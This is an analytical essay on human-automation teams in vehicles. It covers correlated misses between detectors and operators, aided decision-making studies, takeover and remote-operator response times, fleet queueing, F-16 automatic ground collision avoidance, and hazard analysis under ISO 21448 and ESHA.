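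Separate tests of the machine and the operator would not reveal this dependence, because their individual hit rates are still 98% and 90%. The alarm log would not help much either, since about 1.4% of the team's alarms would still be real. To find it, testers have to take the hazards that the machine missed and count how many the operator missed too. There are only 20 such hazards in a million encounters, so this takes either a great deal of driving or staged tests. Any calculation that chains safeguards together, such as an event tree, needs this conditional miss rate. Dependence slightly lowers the miss rate of "both", from 11.8% to 11%, because more of the misses coincide.

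Poor visibility alone can make the two observers' errors dependent, even when neither observer influences the other. For example, a tenth of hazards might occur in fog, where the machine misses 11% and the operator 55%, while in clear weather they miss 1% and 5%. Their average miss rates are again 2% and 10%. Within each kind of weather their errors are independent, yet both miss 0.65% of all hazards, more than three times the 0.2% found by multiplying the averages. Over nine-tenths of these joint misses happen in fog. An analyst who knows about the fog can get the right answer by calculating the two cases separately.

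Shared sensors can have a stronger effect. If a remote operator and the detection software rely on the same camera, a dirty lens hides the same things from both. A second camera helps if it is mounted elsewhere, and a radar may help more because fog affects it less. Neogi and colleagues, in slides on aircraft design, state the general principle as "dissimilarity will keep you alive". They also warn engineers about using one model of the system as the only source of truth, because a mistake in it can cause failures in everything built from it.

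The remaining cause is the operator's reliance on the machine, which can make two observers with separate sensors behave almost like one.

### Reliance and compliance

Reliance means relaxing when no alarm sounds, and compliance means acting when one does. Both are reasonable responses to a good machine. Reliance frees the operator to do other things, which is often why the company bought the machine. But the operator then looks least carefully when no alarm sounds, which is when all of the machine's misses happen.

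Medical experiments show how much a wrong verdict can mislead people who could otherwise have found the answer. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching for cancers had the highest sensitivity with correct computer prompts, lower sensitivity without prompts and the lowest with wrong prompts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, and more experienced radiologists were less affected but still misled. Reading mammograms differs from watching a road, and a wrong suggestion differs from a missing alert, but by comparison it seems moderate to assume that an operator misses half of the hazards the machine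 misses.

When operators discover that the machine misses hazards, they tend to rely on it less and look for themselves more often. This makes their errors more independent of the machine's but adds to their workload. Long periods without a discovered miss have the opposite effect.

False alarms mainly reduce compliance. Under the "either" rule in the example, the team gets about 70 alarms for every real hazard, and an operator who has checked dozens of false alarms may be slow to check the next one. The operator may also start acting on the machine's alarms only after confirming them, which moves the team from "either" to something close to "both" even though nobody changed the design.

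It is less clear whether a machine's false alarms or its misses do more damage. Earlier research suggested that false alarms do, possibly because they are obvious, whereas the operator may never find out about a miss. But *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* found no evidence of a difference in a simulated baggage screening task with an aid that was right 95% of the time. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a separate experiment on target recognition, participants were less sensitive with an aid that gave many false alarms than in their second block without any aid. The gap was small, at 82% correct against 84%, but an aid that leaves its users slightly worse off is not much use as a second line of defence. Designers should probably test a particular team before choosing the machine's threshold for it.

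### Aided operators and the statistical ideal

Signal detection theory also sets an upper limit on what two observers can achieve together. If their errors are independent, and each contributes the strength of the evidence instead of a bare yes or no, the best possible sensitivity is:

d′(team) = √(d′ₘ² + d′ₒ²)

For the machine and operator in the example, this gives a combined sensitivity of 5.0, compared with 4.1 for the machine alone. The pair can reach 5.0 only if the more sensitive observer's judgments are given more weight.

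Bartlett and McCarley tested how close people come to this limit. Across three experiments, 113 people judged whether images made of random dots contained more orange or more blue. The task was hard because the colours were split 52 to 48. On half of the experimental trials, participants first saw the verdict of an automated aid with a d′ of 3, and they were free to disagree with it. The researchers told them truthfully that the aid was right 93% of the time.

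The aid raised participants' sensitivity by 0.48 in the first experiment, 0.55 in the second and 0.58 in the third, but sensitivity stayed about 1.0 below the ideal each time. Participants using the aid also did worse than the "either" rule would have done if applied mechanically to their unaided answers and the aid's. In the first two experiments, they would clearly have done better by copying the aid every time. The difference in the third experiment was in the same direction but narrowly missed the researchers' criterion.

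Two changes to the set-up made little difference. In the first and third experiments, the aid showed both a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence, which should have helped participants judge when to trust it. These participants did no better than those in the second experiment, who saw only the colour. In the third experiment, participants also won or lost points for each answer, but this did not bring them noticeably closer to the ideal.

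Of seven models of how people might combine their own judgments with the aid's, the one that best matched overall sensitivity was one in which the person defers to the aid at random, with a probability equal to the aid's average accuracy. This match does not prove that people follow that strategy. Participants leaned towards the aid's answer, but by far less than the model predicts.

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the shortfall seen with coloured dots and extended the finding to simulated security screening. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed five experiments in which people compared faces with the help of a recognition system. The aided participants consistently did worse than the system alone. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking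 Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that human-automation teams were also substantially less efficient than pairs of human collaborators.

A more reliable aid doesn't necessarily bring people closer to ideal performance. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time, and only the two better ones improved people's discrimination. But in *Leaving money on the table*, an experiment with 127 participants, performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable, and also when the task was hardest. This is probably because people don't increase their dependence on the aid enough when it improves or the task gets harder.

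This seems to contradict the finding that radiologists followed wrong advice too readily. Both results would make sense if people give a machine's advice moderate weight and adjust that weight too little for how good the advice is in each case. They would then follow some bad advice and overrule some good advice. If so, telling operators to trust the machine more, or less, would reduce one error but increase the other. They need a way to recognise when the machine is likely to be wrong.

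How much an aid helps also depends on the operator's expertise. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an aid improved the detection performance of novices but not of certified screeners, who were already far better. An aid tested on students may therefore help professionals less than the results suggest.

Showing operators what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next has had more encouraging results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. It found a promising effect on awareness and performance, without extra mental workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task and the display, so such displays are worth trying, but their benefit is not yet guaranteed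 and should be measured.

### The meta-analysis of human-AI combinations

The largest body of evidence on people working with AI comes from outside transport. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a preregistered analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons.

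The results are expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. The person and AI together did better than the person alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, adding an AI helped the person, but using whichever was better alone would have helped more.

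The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments in the collection used an AI with 73% accuracy on each of three tasks. In one task, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. In another, people classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This judgment mattered a great deal because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied.

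In the meta-analysis, explaining the AI's answer or stating its confidence made no significant difference on average. This fits the dot experiments but fits less well with the review of transparency by Van de Merwe and colleagues. The review covered safety-critical work, including supervision of machines over time, while most tasks in the meta-analysis were single choices from a fixed set of options. That may explain why the findings differ, though nobody has shown that it does.

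These results may not carry over to hazards. The experiments varied widely, and the average combines positive and negative results. Most measured overall accuracy, which is a poor guide to performance on rare hazards. In the example with one hazard per 1,000 encounters, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate but miss every hazard. Vaccaro and colleagues say that keeping people involved may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. The meta-analysis also excludes tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI beforehand, as many vehicles do. Their average effect was 0.22, but so uncertain that the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

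Newer AI has not changed the pattern so far. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from the same group, puts the combination's advantage over people alone at 0.53, from 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of the better performer. This shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference does not show that combinations are getting worse.

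*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 meta-analysis, argues that people fail to adapt to the AI because too little is done to help them learn, and calls for experiments that test learning directly. This is a fair point for operators, who work with the same machine for months. But practice with feedback does not solve the problem quickly. Bartlett and McCarley's participants were told after every trial whether they had been right, and they still performed well below the ideal at the end of a 45-minute session. An operator on the road gets much less feedback, particularly about hazards that both observers missed and that caused no accident.

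### A degraded battery in a drone fleet

In most of these experiments, observers are given the evidence and the question at the same time. In a fleet, somebody has to decide when to check, and the person who checks may not have the relevant information. The Penn State simulation of drone deliveries dealt with this problem in a model of a cookie delivery service that flew 30 missions in a day. If nobody noticed that a vehicle's battery had degraded, the vehicle would eventually take off without enough energy to complete its flight.

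The simulation generated a monitoring task for each mismatch between authority and responsibility. This trigger is realistic because a remote pilot can delegate authority to the automation but remains legally responsible for the flight under FAA rules, as Amy Pritchett, who led the research, explains in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*.

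Neogi and colleagues report a comparison of basic, full and extended monitoring by their detection and false alarm rates. None could be perfect because, according to their slides, the members of the team have different knowledge and information, and the monitoring happens at a different time from the action. For example, a battery's charge may be normal when an operator checks it before the last delivery but not an hour later, and a more careful check would not help.

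Measured performance also depended on the standard the researchers used. A battery may hold less charge than an idealised model predicts and still have enough for a short mission. A warning about that battery would count as a hit when judged against the model, but as a false alarm when judged by whether the mission could be completed. Anyone who quotes a team's detection rate therefore has to say what counts as a hazard.

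Every form of monitoring added work and required team members to share more information. When the workload rose, they postponed checks until the checks were no longer useful. A late delivery has immediate consequences, but a skipped check usually goes unnoticed unless something goes wrong. The second observer in a calculation like the one above may therefore be absent at the busiest times, without any record of the absence. Airline procedures address this by making monitoring an explicit duty of the crew, and Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of operation may need something similar.

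## Resolving a hazard in the time available

Detecting a hazard prevents harm only if enough time remains to act on it. The available time runs from when the hazard becomes detectable to the last moment when action can still prevent harm. Within that time, the machine must detect the hazard and alert the operator, the data link must carry the signals, and the operator must understand the situation, decide what to do and act.

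### From first sight to last effective action

Suppose a driverless shuttle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a stationary obstacle comes into view 75 metres ahead. The shuttle can brake at 5 m/s², but only a remote operator can order the stop. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which is 22.5 metres here. The shuttle must therefore start braking within 3.5 seconds, the time it takes to travel the other 52.5 metres at its current speed.

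| Step | Time used | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle comes into view, 75 m ahead | – | 5.0 s until impact |
| Reserve for braking (22.5 m at full speed) | 1.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Machine detects the obstacle and raises an alert | 0.5 s | 3.0 s |
| Data link carries the pictures out and the command back | 0.3 s | 2.7 s |
| Operator understands, decides and acts | up to 2.7 s | 0 s |

For an obstacle at distance d, the general formula is:

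operator's time = d/v − v/2a − machine and link delays

The operator might take 1.6 seconds to find the right screen and recognise the obstacle, 0.7 seconds to decide to stop and 0.5 seconds to press the button. The total of 2.8 seconds is a tenth of a second too long, so the shuttle hits the obstacle at 3.9 metres per second. If the operator is half a second late, the shuttle hits it at 8.7 metres per second, more than half the original speed. If the operator is 1.5 seconds late, the shuttle hits the obstacle before it has begun to brake.

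The operator's time is sensitive to the other numbers too:

| Change to the example | Operator's time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 s |
| Speed of 10 m/s instead of 15 | 5.7 s |
| Speed of 20 m/s | about 1 s |
| Wet road, braking at 3 m/s² | 1.7 s |
| Obstacle visible only from 60 m | 1.7 s |
| Link delay of 1 s instead of 0.3 | 2.0 s |

Speed matters most because it shortens the time to impact and lengthens the braking distance. Driving a third slower more than doubles the time the operator has to resolve the hazard.

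Studies of drivers usually define the time budget differently, as the time until the car would reach the obstacle or another system limit at its current speed. By that definition, the shuttle's budget is 5 seconds. To compare budgets across the two definitions, the braking reserve has to be subtracted from this longer time. The reserve is 1.5 seconds for the shuttle and about 2.8 seconds for a car at 100 km/h with the same brakes.

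### How long drivers take to respond

Most measurements come from people sitting in an automated car who are asked to take over. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that researchers often set the threshold for that input at a two-degree turn of the wheel or a 10% press of the brake pedal. The usual baseline is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average was 2.72 seconds, almost exactly the time the shuttle's operator has.

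That match is less reassuring than it looks because the figure averages the mean takeover times from 520 experimental conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. In urgent conditions, mostly those with no more than about 8 seconds until a collision, the average was 2.25 seconds. Zhang and colleagues point out that drivers may take longer because they want to check the mirrors first, not because they are unable to respond faster.

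Response times also changed when researchers varied other conditions within one experiment. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over, so an experiment with many repetitions makes them look faster than they would be in their first real emergency. They also responded about 1.4 seconds faster to requests that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, although few studies made this comparison. Age had no consistent effect.

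The spread of response times matters more than the average because the slowest responses are the most likely to end in a collision. The review by Liang and colleagues lists an experiment in which younger drivers in light traffic, with nothing else to do, took 2.58 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.97 seconds. If an operator's times had the same average and spread and followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for response times with a long tail, about 38% of responses would take longer than the 2.7 seconds available, even though the average is shorter. One in twenty would take longer than 4.4 seconds. In dense traffic, the drivers' average was 3.52 seconds, and about three-quarters of such responses would be too late for the shuttle. These drivers had 7 seconds until impact, so people with only 5 would probably respond faster.

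The baseline may be too low or too high for real roads. Zhang and colleagues note that the averages leave out drivers who never reacted, which makes people look faster than they are. But nearly all the experiments used simulators, where a collision hurts nobody and drivers may feel less need to hurry. The review by Liang and colleagues describes 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. It is unsafe to apply those times to people watching a film or working in a control room.

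### From the first response to good control

A driver who has touched the brake has not yet resolved the hazard. *Determinants of take-over time* warns that a short takeover time can be a bad sign, since some experiments found fast responses with severe braking or steering.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, studied what happens after the driver's first response. In a simulator, 57 people did a memory task while their car drove itself at 100 km/h. Seven seconds before it would have reached a crash ahead, the car signalled them to take over and steer round the crash. Each person did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and different versions of the memory task. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic people braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less satisfied with their performance.

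The takeover buffer is the part of the 7 seconds that remained after the driver took control. Drivers performed best and were most comfortable with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. Those who completed their evasive action within a second of taking control did worse, probably because they rushed. Most participants would have liked more than 7 seconds in total. The researchers propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. Under that rule, someone who needs 2.7 seconds to respond should get about 9 seconds before impact, while the shuttle has 5. Mercedes-Benz allows drivers 10 seconds on real roads.

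Every request came 7 seconds before impact, so only drivers who responded within 1 to 2 seconds had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a longer buffer from the possibility that quick responders were better drivers or faced an easier situation. The participants also never tried the variable time budgets. The finding that people wanted more time is better supported, but it concerns comfort more than safety.

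Recordings of real driving give a clearer view of the recovery. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems, which the driver has to monitor throughout. It analyzes the 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or followed another car, excluding turns, lane changes and stops at lights. In about two-thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off. The median gap between the two was 0.08 seconds, so the switch takes hardly any time.

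Resolving the conflict took longer. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. A conflict counted as resolved once the car had stopped closing, or regained its earlier margin, for at least a second. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and around a quarter took more than 5 seconds. These are estimates, because in some recordings tracking of the car ahead ended before the conflict did.

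In 78.5% of those cases, the time to collision fell lower in the 5 seconds after the switch than in the 5 seconds before. Ordinary braking also produces this drop. If s is the gap and c the closing speed, the time to collision is s/c, and Wang and Zhou show that it starts to rise only when the relative braking exceeds c²/s. Avoiding the collision takes only half as much, c²/2s. A driver can therefore be braking hard enough to avoid a collision while the time to collision is still falling. Still, the result shows that a safety system should not assume that the danger has passed when the driver takes over.

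The recordings also show how hard drivers braked. In the takeovers that reviewers classed as rapid closing, the median peak deceleration in the first 3 seconds was 3.3 m/s², and only 17% of drivers exceeded 5 m/s². Some may not have needed to brake harder. But if the shuttle's operator used a brake pedal and braked as these drivers did, the time available to respond would fall from 2.7 to 1.9 seconds. A single "stop" command that triggers full braking avoids this loss.

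### Remote operators and the data link

A person in a control room has a harder task than these drivers. The operator cannot feel the vehicle move and relies on whatever video, sound, location and sensor data the link delivers. *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) examines conditions that affect remote operators of driverless Level 4 fleets, including delay, unreliable connections, limited perception and frequent switching between tasks. The analysis is qualitative and gives no response times, but a remote operator probably responds more slowly than a driver who is already facing the right road.

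Link delay shortens the operator's time and makes the picture out of date. If video accounts for 0.2 seconds of the shuttle's 0.3-second delay, the vehicle is 3 metres ahead of where it appears. A steady delay is easier to plan for than one that varies, because the time budget has to be sufficient even when the link is slow. The vehicle can compensate by measuring the delay and adjusting its speed. If the delay rises from 0.3 to 1 second, slowing from 15 to 13.5 metres per second restores the operator's 2.7 seconds. If the link fails, the vehicle has to resolve the hazard alone.

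For these reasons, companies generally intend remote operators to help with situations that are not urgent. Correa-Jullian and colleagues doubt that urgent situations can always be distinguished from others in traffic, where there may not be time to work out how dangerous a situation is. An obstacle that requires only advice at first can become an emergency if a cyclist swerves to avoid it.

### One operator and many vehicles

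So far the operator has been free to answer immediately. In a fleet, the operator may be busy with another vehicle, and the wait reduces the time left to resolve the hazard. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate of the wait.

Imagine 43 vehicles that each ask for help once every four hours, and one operator who spends a minute on each request on average. The operator receives λ = 43/4 = 10.75 requests an hour and could handle μ = 60. The share of time for which the operator is busy is:

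ρ = λ/μ = 10.75/60 = 18%

The mean wait before the operator turns to a request is:

W = ρ/(μ − λ) = 0.18/49.25 hours = about 13 seconds

In 82% of cases the operator is free and answers at once. In the other 18%, the vehicle waits 73 seconds on average, so few waits are close to the overall average. A vehicle with 2.7 seconds to spare would be too late in about one case in six, even if the operator then understood and acted instantly.

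If each vehicle makes five times as many requests, one every 48 minutes, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the mean wait rises to nearly nine minutes. The wait grows much faster than the workload because a busy operator has little free time to catch up after a cluster of requests.

The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that handling times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, and that the operator takes requests in order and never needs a break. It also assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however many vehicles are waiting. But in a fleet of 43, a vehicle that is already waiting probably won't send another request. Allowing for this hardly affects the quiet case, but it cuts the mean wait in the busy one to a little over three minutes, which is still far too long for a moving vehicle with an obstacle ahead.

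Pooling operators shortens the wait considerably. In the table below, five operators share 215 vehicles, still 43 per operator. The figures use the simple assumptions and do not correct for vehicles that are already waiting.

| Arrangement | Operators' busy time | Requests that have to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, request every 4 hours | 18% | 18% | 13 s |
| Five operators, request every 4 hours | 18% | 0.2% | less than 0.1 s |
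| One operator, request every 48 minutes | 90% | 90% | 8.6 min |
| Five operators, request every 48 minutes | 90% | 75% | 87 s |
| Five operators, request every 48 minutes, 65 s each | 97% | 93% | 6.8 min |

With a pool, a vehicle waits only when all five operators are busy. However, an operator who has never dealt with a vehicle before may need a few extra seconds to understand its situation, and the last row shows that at high workloads, five extra seconds per request eliminate most of the gain. Pooling also helps much less when requests are not independent. For example, a power cut that puts out traffic lights, as in San Francisco, can make many robotaxis request help at the same time.

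The queue covers only vehicles that need nothing from the operator between requests. Rebensky and colleagues cite studies in which operators tracking targets with drones did better with two vehicles than with one but struggled with three or more. In another study they cite, controlling four vehicles overloaded the operator for most of the mission, particularly when the task also involved communication. Those operators had to follow what each vehicle was doing. A ratio of vehicles to operators that works for occasional requests is therefore no evidence that one person could watch the same number of vehicles for hazards the vehicles have missed.

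### Earlier warnings

If the operator has too little time to respond, the system can raise the alert sooner. Based on the light-traffic figures for drivers, the shuttle would have to detect the obstacle from about 119 metres instead of 75 to allow enough time for 99 in 100 responses. That may require better sensors, a map or a message from another vehicle.

The extra time is useful because people don't spend all of it responding. In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, drivers given time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took over in a mean of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively. With the longest budget, they had on average about 12 seconds left after their first response, compared with less than one second with the shortest.

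Earlier warnings, however, are more likely to be wrong or unnecessary, because a distant object is harder to identify and many apparent hazards disappear without any action, as when a pedestrian steps back or the car ahead moves off. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Recommended warning times in the reviewed studies range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies tested different speeds and traffic and partly because some aimed for safety and others for comfort. A two-stage warning, with a first signal to prepare and a second to act, is a reasonable compromise, but a longer gap between the signals is not always better. In an experiment cited in *Adaptive Time Budgets*, drivers were most satisfied with a gap of 7 seconds, while 9 seconds led them to pay more attention to their other task.

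### Stopping first and asking afterwards

A vehicle can also head for a minimal risk condition before it contacts the operator. If the shuttle starts braking at a gentle 2 m/s² as soon as it detects the obstacle, half a second after the obstacle comes into view, it stops after 56 metres of braking, 11 metres short of it. The stop takes 7.5 seconds, during which the operator can look at the pictures and cancel the braking if the obstacle turns out to be a plastic bag.

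If a vehicle stops itself when it cannot identify a possible hazard, the operator no longer has a deadline for deciding whether to stop it, and a 13-second wait for an operator becomes an inconvenience. This is probably the best option for a slow road vehicle. It is less suitable where stopping creates another hazard, such as on a motorway or a railway crossing, and an aeroplane cannot stop in flight. Vehicles that stop too readily also block traffic and send more requests to operators. A vehicle also will not stop itself in response to a failure it has not detected.

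### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The remaining option is to let the machine act when the person no longer has time. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this on F-16 fighters. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often while distracted, disoriented or unconscious.

The F-16 had six manual warning systems before Auto GCAS, but its accident rate per flight hour had not changed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and many warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched the systems off. The developers concluded that a new system had to be "nuisance free" and able to recover the aircraft by itself.

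Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position and velocity and a digital terrain map to predict whether it is about to hit the ground, as Doby (2014) explained in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* when the Air Force was about to introduce the system. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the calculation also accounts for how the aircraft can manoeuvre. If a collision is imminent, the system waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to act but can override the manoeuvre.

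The same reasoning applies to an aircraft as to the shuttle's brakes. In an invented example, an aircraft flies at 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, so it gets 100 metres closer to flat ground every second. A 5 g pull-up from that dive loses about 134 metres of height at constant speed. The last effective moment is therefore about 1.3 seconds before impact, plus the time needed to roll level and build up the pull. The pilot can use all the time before that moment to resolve the hazard.

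Acting so late also helps the system avoid nuisance activations. Fighter pilots fly low and dive on purpose, and a recovery during a deliberate manoeuvre would disrupt the mission and lead them to distrust the system. If it acts only after an attentive pilot would already have pulled up, it rarely interferes. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Pilots may switch off a system that interferes with their flying, and it then cannot recover the aircraft at all. The same paper describes using a pilot-activated recovery system to develop the nuisance criteria.

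One rescue shows why the override has to be optional. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 dived towards the ground, according to Air Combat Command. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, realised that the student could not wake up in time. Less than four seconds before impact, the student's aircraft rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off. A system that required the pilot's consent would not have saved him, and neither would the instructor, who had detected the hazard but could not fly the student's aircraft.

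AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* reported that the system had been credited with saving four lives by September 2016. An undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The page also states that controlled flight into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of these.

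The evidence for individual saves is strong when the pilot was unconscious, because nobody else could have recovered the aircraft, but weaker when a distracted pilot might still have pulled up. The 98% figure is the laboratory's own claim about its technology, and a count of saves does not show how often the system intervened unnecessarily or failed to intervene. Even so, automatic recovery has documented saves, whereas six warning systems had left the accident rate unchanged.

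Auto GCAS has advantages that automatic systems in most other vehicles lack. The ground doesn't move, a map shows where it is, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. A car's software has to identify obstacles that appear without notice, and braking hard for a false one can cause a rear-end collision. Automatic braking can still make up for a slow or weak human response. Wang and Zhou mention dynamic brake support, which adds braking force when the driver brakes too gently to avoid a crash, and suggest assessing the need for it throughout the seconds after the driver takes over. Drones would also need more than a terrain map, because one would not have shown the raised boom at Tolleson.

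## Hazards from the wider operating environment

Many of the hazards that an automated vehicle encounters are unrelated to its task. A delivery robot carrying a parcel from a shop to a door, for example, may encounter dogs, roadworks, snow and fire crews on the pavement. Designers can look for such hazards before the robot enters service, but the robot and its operators have to detect any that the designers missed.

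### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers systems that work as designed but meet conditions they cannot handle. Engineers call its subject the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software.

A triggering condition is a specific circumstance in a driving scenario that exposes an insufficiency in the system, either a gap in its specification or a limit on its performance, and so sets off a hazardous reaction. For example, low sun behind a traffic light may expose a camera's inability to make out a red light against glare, so the car runs the light. Nothing has broken, so a search for faulty parts would not find the problem.

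In outline, the analysis has six steps:

1. Describe the function, its operational design domain and its known limits.
2. Identify the hazardous behaviours that could result, and judge how much harm they could do.
3. Look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could produce those behaviours. The analyst can start from a component (what would blind this camera?) or from the surroundings (what happens on this street?).
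4. Reduce the risk by improving the design, restricting the domain or giving a task to the operator.
5. Test the known scenarios, then search for unknown ones.
6. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release, and keep looking for new triggering conditions in service.

The fifth step is the hardest, because engineers can't write a test for a condition nobody has thought of. They drive varied routes and run varied simulations in the hope of meeting such conditions, but meeting none only limits how often they could occur. If a robot makes N typical, independent trips without a hazardous surprise, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N per trip, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 such trips, the rate could still be about one surprise per 1,000 trips, which would average one a day for a fleet making 1,000 trips a day.

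### Encounters outside the mission

Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA) is a method for finding hazards that an analysis of the task would miss. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues describe it in *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (2014). They criticize conventional methods for starting from the robot's mission and working through how each part of it could go wrong, because an autonomous robot may spend much of its time dealing with things unrelated to its mission.

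The analyst first describes where the robot will operate, then lists what it could encounter there, including things unrelated to its mission. Guide words prompt the analyst to consider background features such as terrain and weather, then objects, and then people, animals and other machines that act on their own. For each entry, the analyst asks how an encounter could cause harm, how serious the harm would be and what could prevent it. The developers tested the method in small trials at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in 2011 and 2012. The trials were enough to show that the method is workable, but not how many hazards it misses.

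The two methods work well together because ESHA identifies encounters and ISO 21448 provides a way to explain how each one leads to harm. The table applies both to a hypothetical delivery robot that travels on pavements at walking pace. ISO 21448 does not cover pavement robots, but its reasoning still applies.

| Encounter | Triggering condition | Insufficiency | Hazardous behaviour | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
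| Dog on a lead | A thin lead stretches between dog and owner | Sensors miss the lead | Robot drives between them and trips the owner | Treat a dog and the nearest person as one obstacle |
| Fire crew | A flat hose lies across the pavement | Software classes the hose as drivable ground | Robot snags the hose | Close the street to robots when the fire service sends an alert |
| Snow | Snow hides the kerb | Robot uses the kerb to locate the road | Robot rolls into traffic | Suspend service when snow covers the kerbs |
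| Power cut | The pedestrian signal is dark | Robot may cross only on green | Robot waits on the kerb ramp and blocks a wheelchair user | Back away from the ramp, then ask the operator |
| Child | A child climbs on while the robot waits | No sensor measures the load | Robot sets off with the child on top | Weigh the load before moving |

The measures for the fire crew and the snow depend on information that the robot may be unable to collect itself, so somebody has to supply it in time. The list also depends on when the analyst surveys the route, since a crane like the one at Tolleson may not be there yet.

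### Recognising the edge of the domain

Once designers have restricted the operational design domain, a person or a system has to notice when the vehicle is about to leave it. Some limits are easy to check. A vehicle can compare its position with a map of the approved area, and a weather service can report wind and temperature.

Other limits depend on what the vehicle is doing. Suppose the driverless shuttle from the earlier examples brakes by itself at 5 m/s², half a second after an obstacle comes into view. It needs 30 metres of clear road to stop from 15 m/s, but only 15 metres from 10 m/s. In thickening fog it can stay within its domain by slowing down, as long as it can tell how far it can see. This is hard because an empty road and a road hidden by fog can both produce an empty list of obstacles.

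Unfamiliar objects cause a similar problem. Software trained to sort objects into a fixed set of classes may confidently put a strange object into one of them, so engineers can't rely on low confidence to reveal unfamiliar objects. They can also compare readings from different sensors or check how closely a scene resembles the training data. Both methods require a threshold, and a sensitive one will stop the vehicle for many harmless oddities. Correa-Jullian and colleagues treat the confidence threshold for an automatic fallback as part of the vehicle's risk tolerance, which seems right, because whoever sets it decides how much uncertainty the public has to accept.

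Emergency scenes are difficult even when each object in them is familiar. In a letter of 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, told developers that driverless vehicles had repeatedly interfered with first responders. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), the agency had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. A person who sees a few of these signs together understands that the usual rules of the road no longer apply, but software may miss this even if it identifies each cone correctly.

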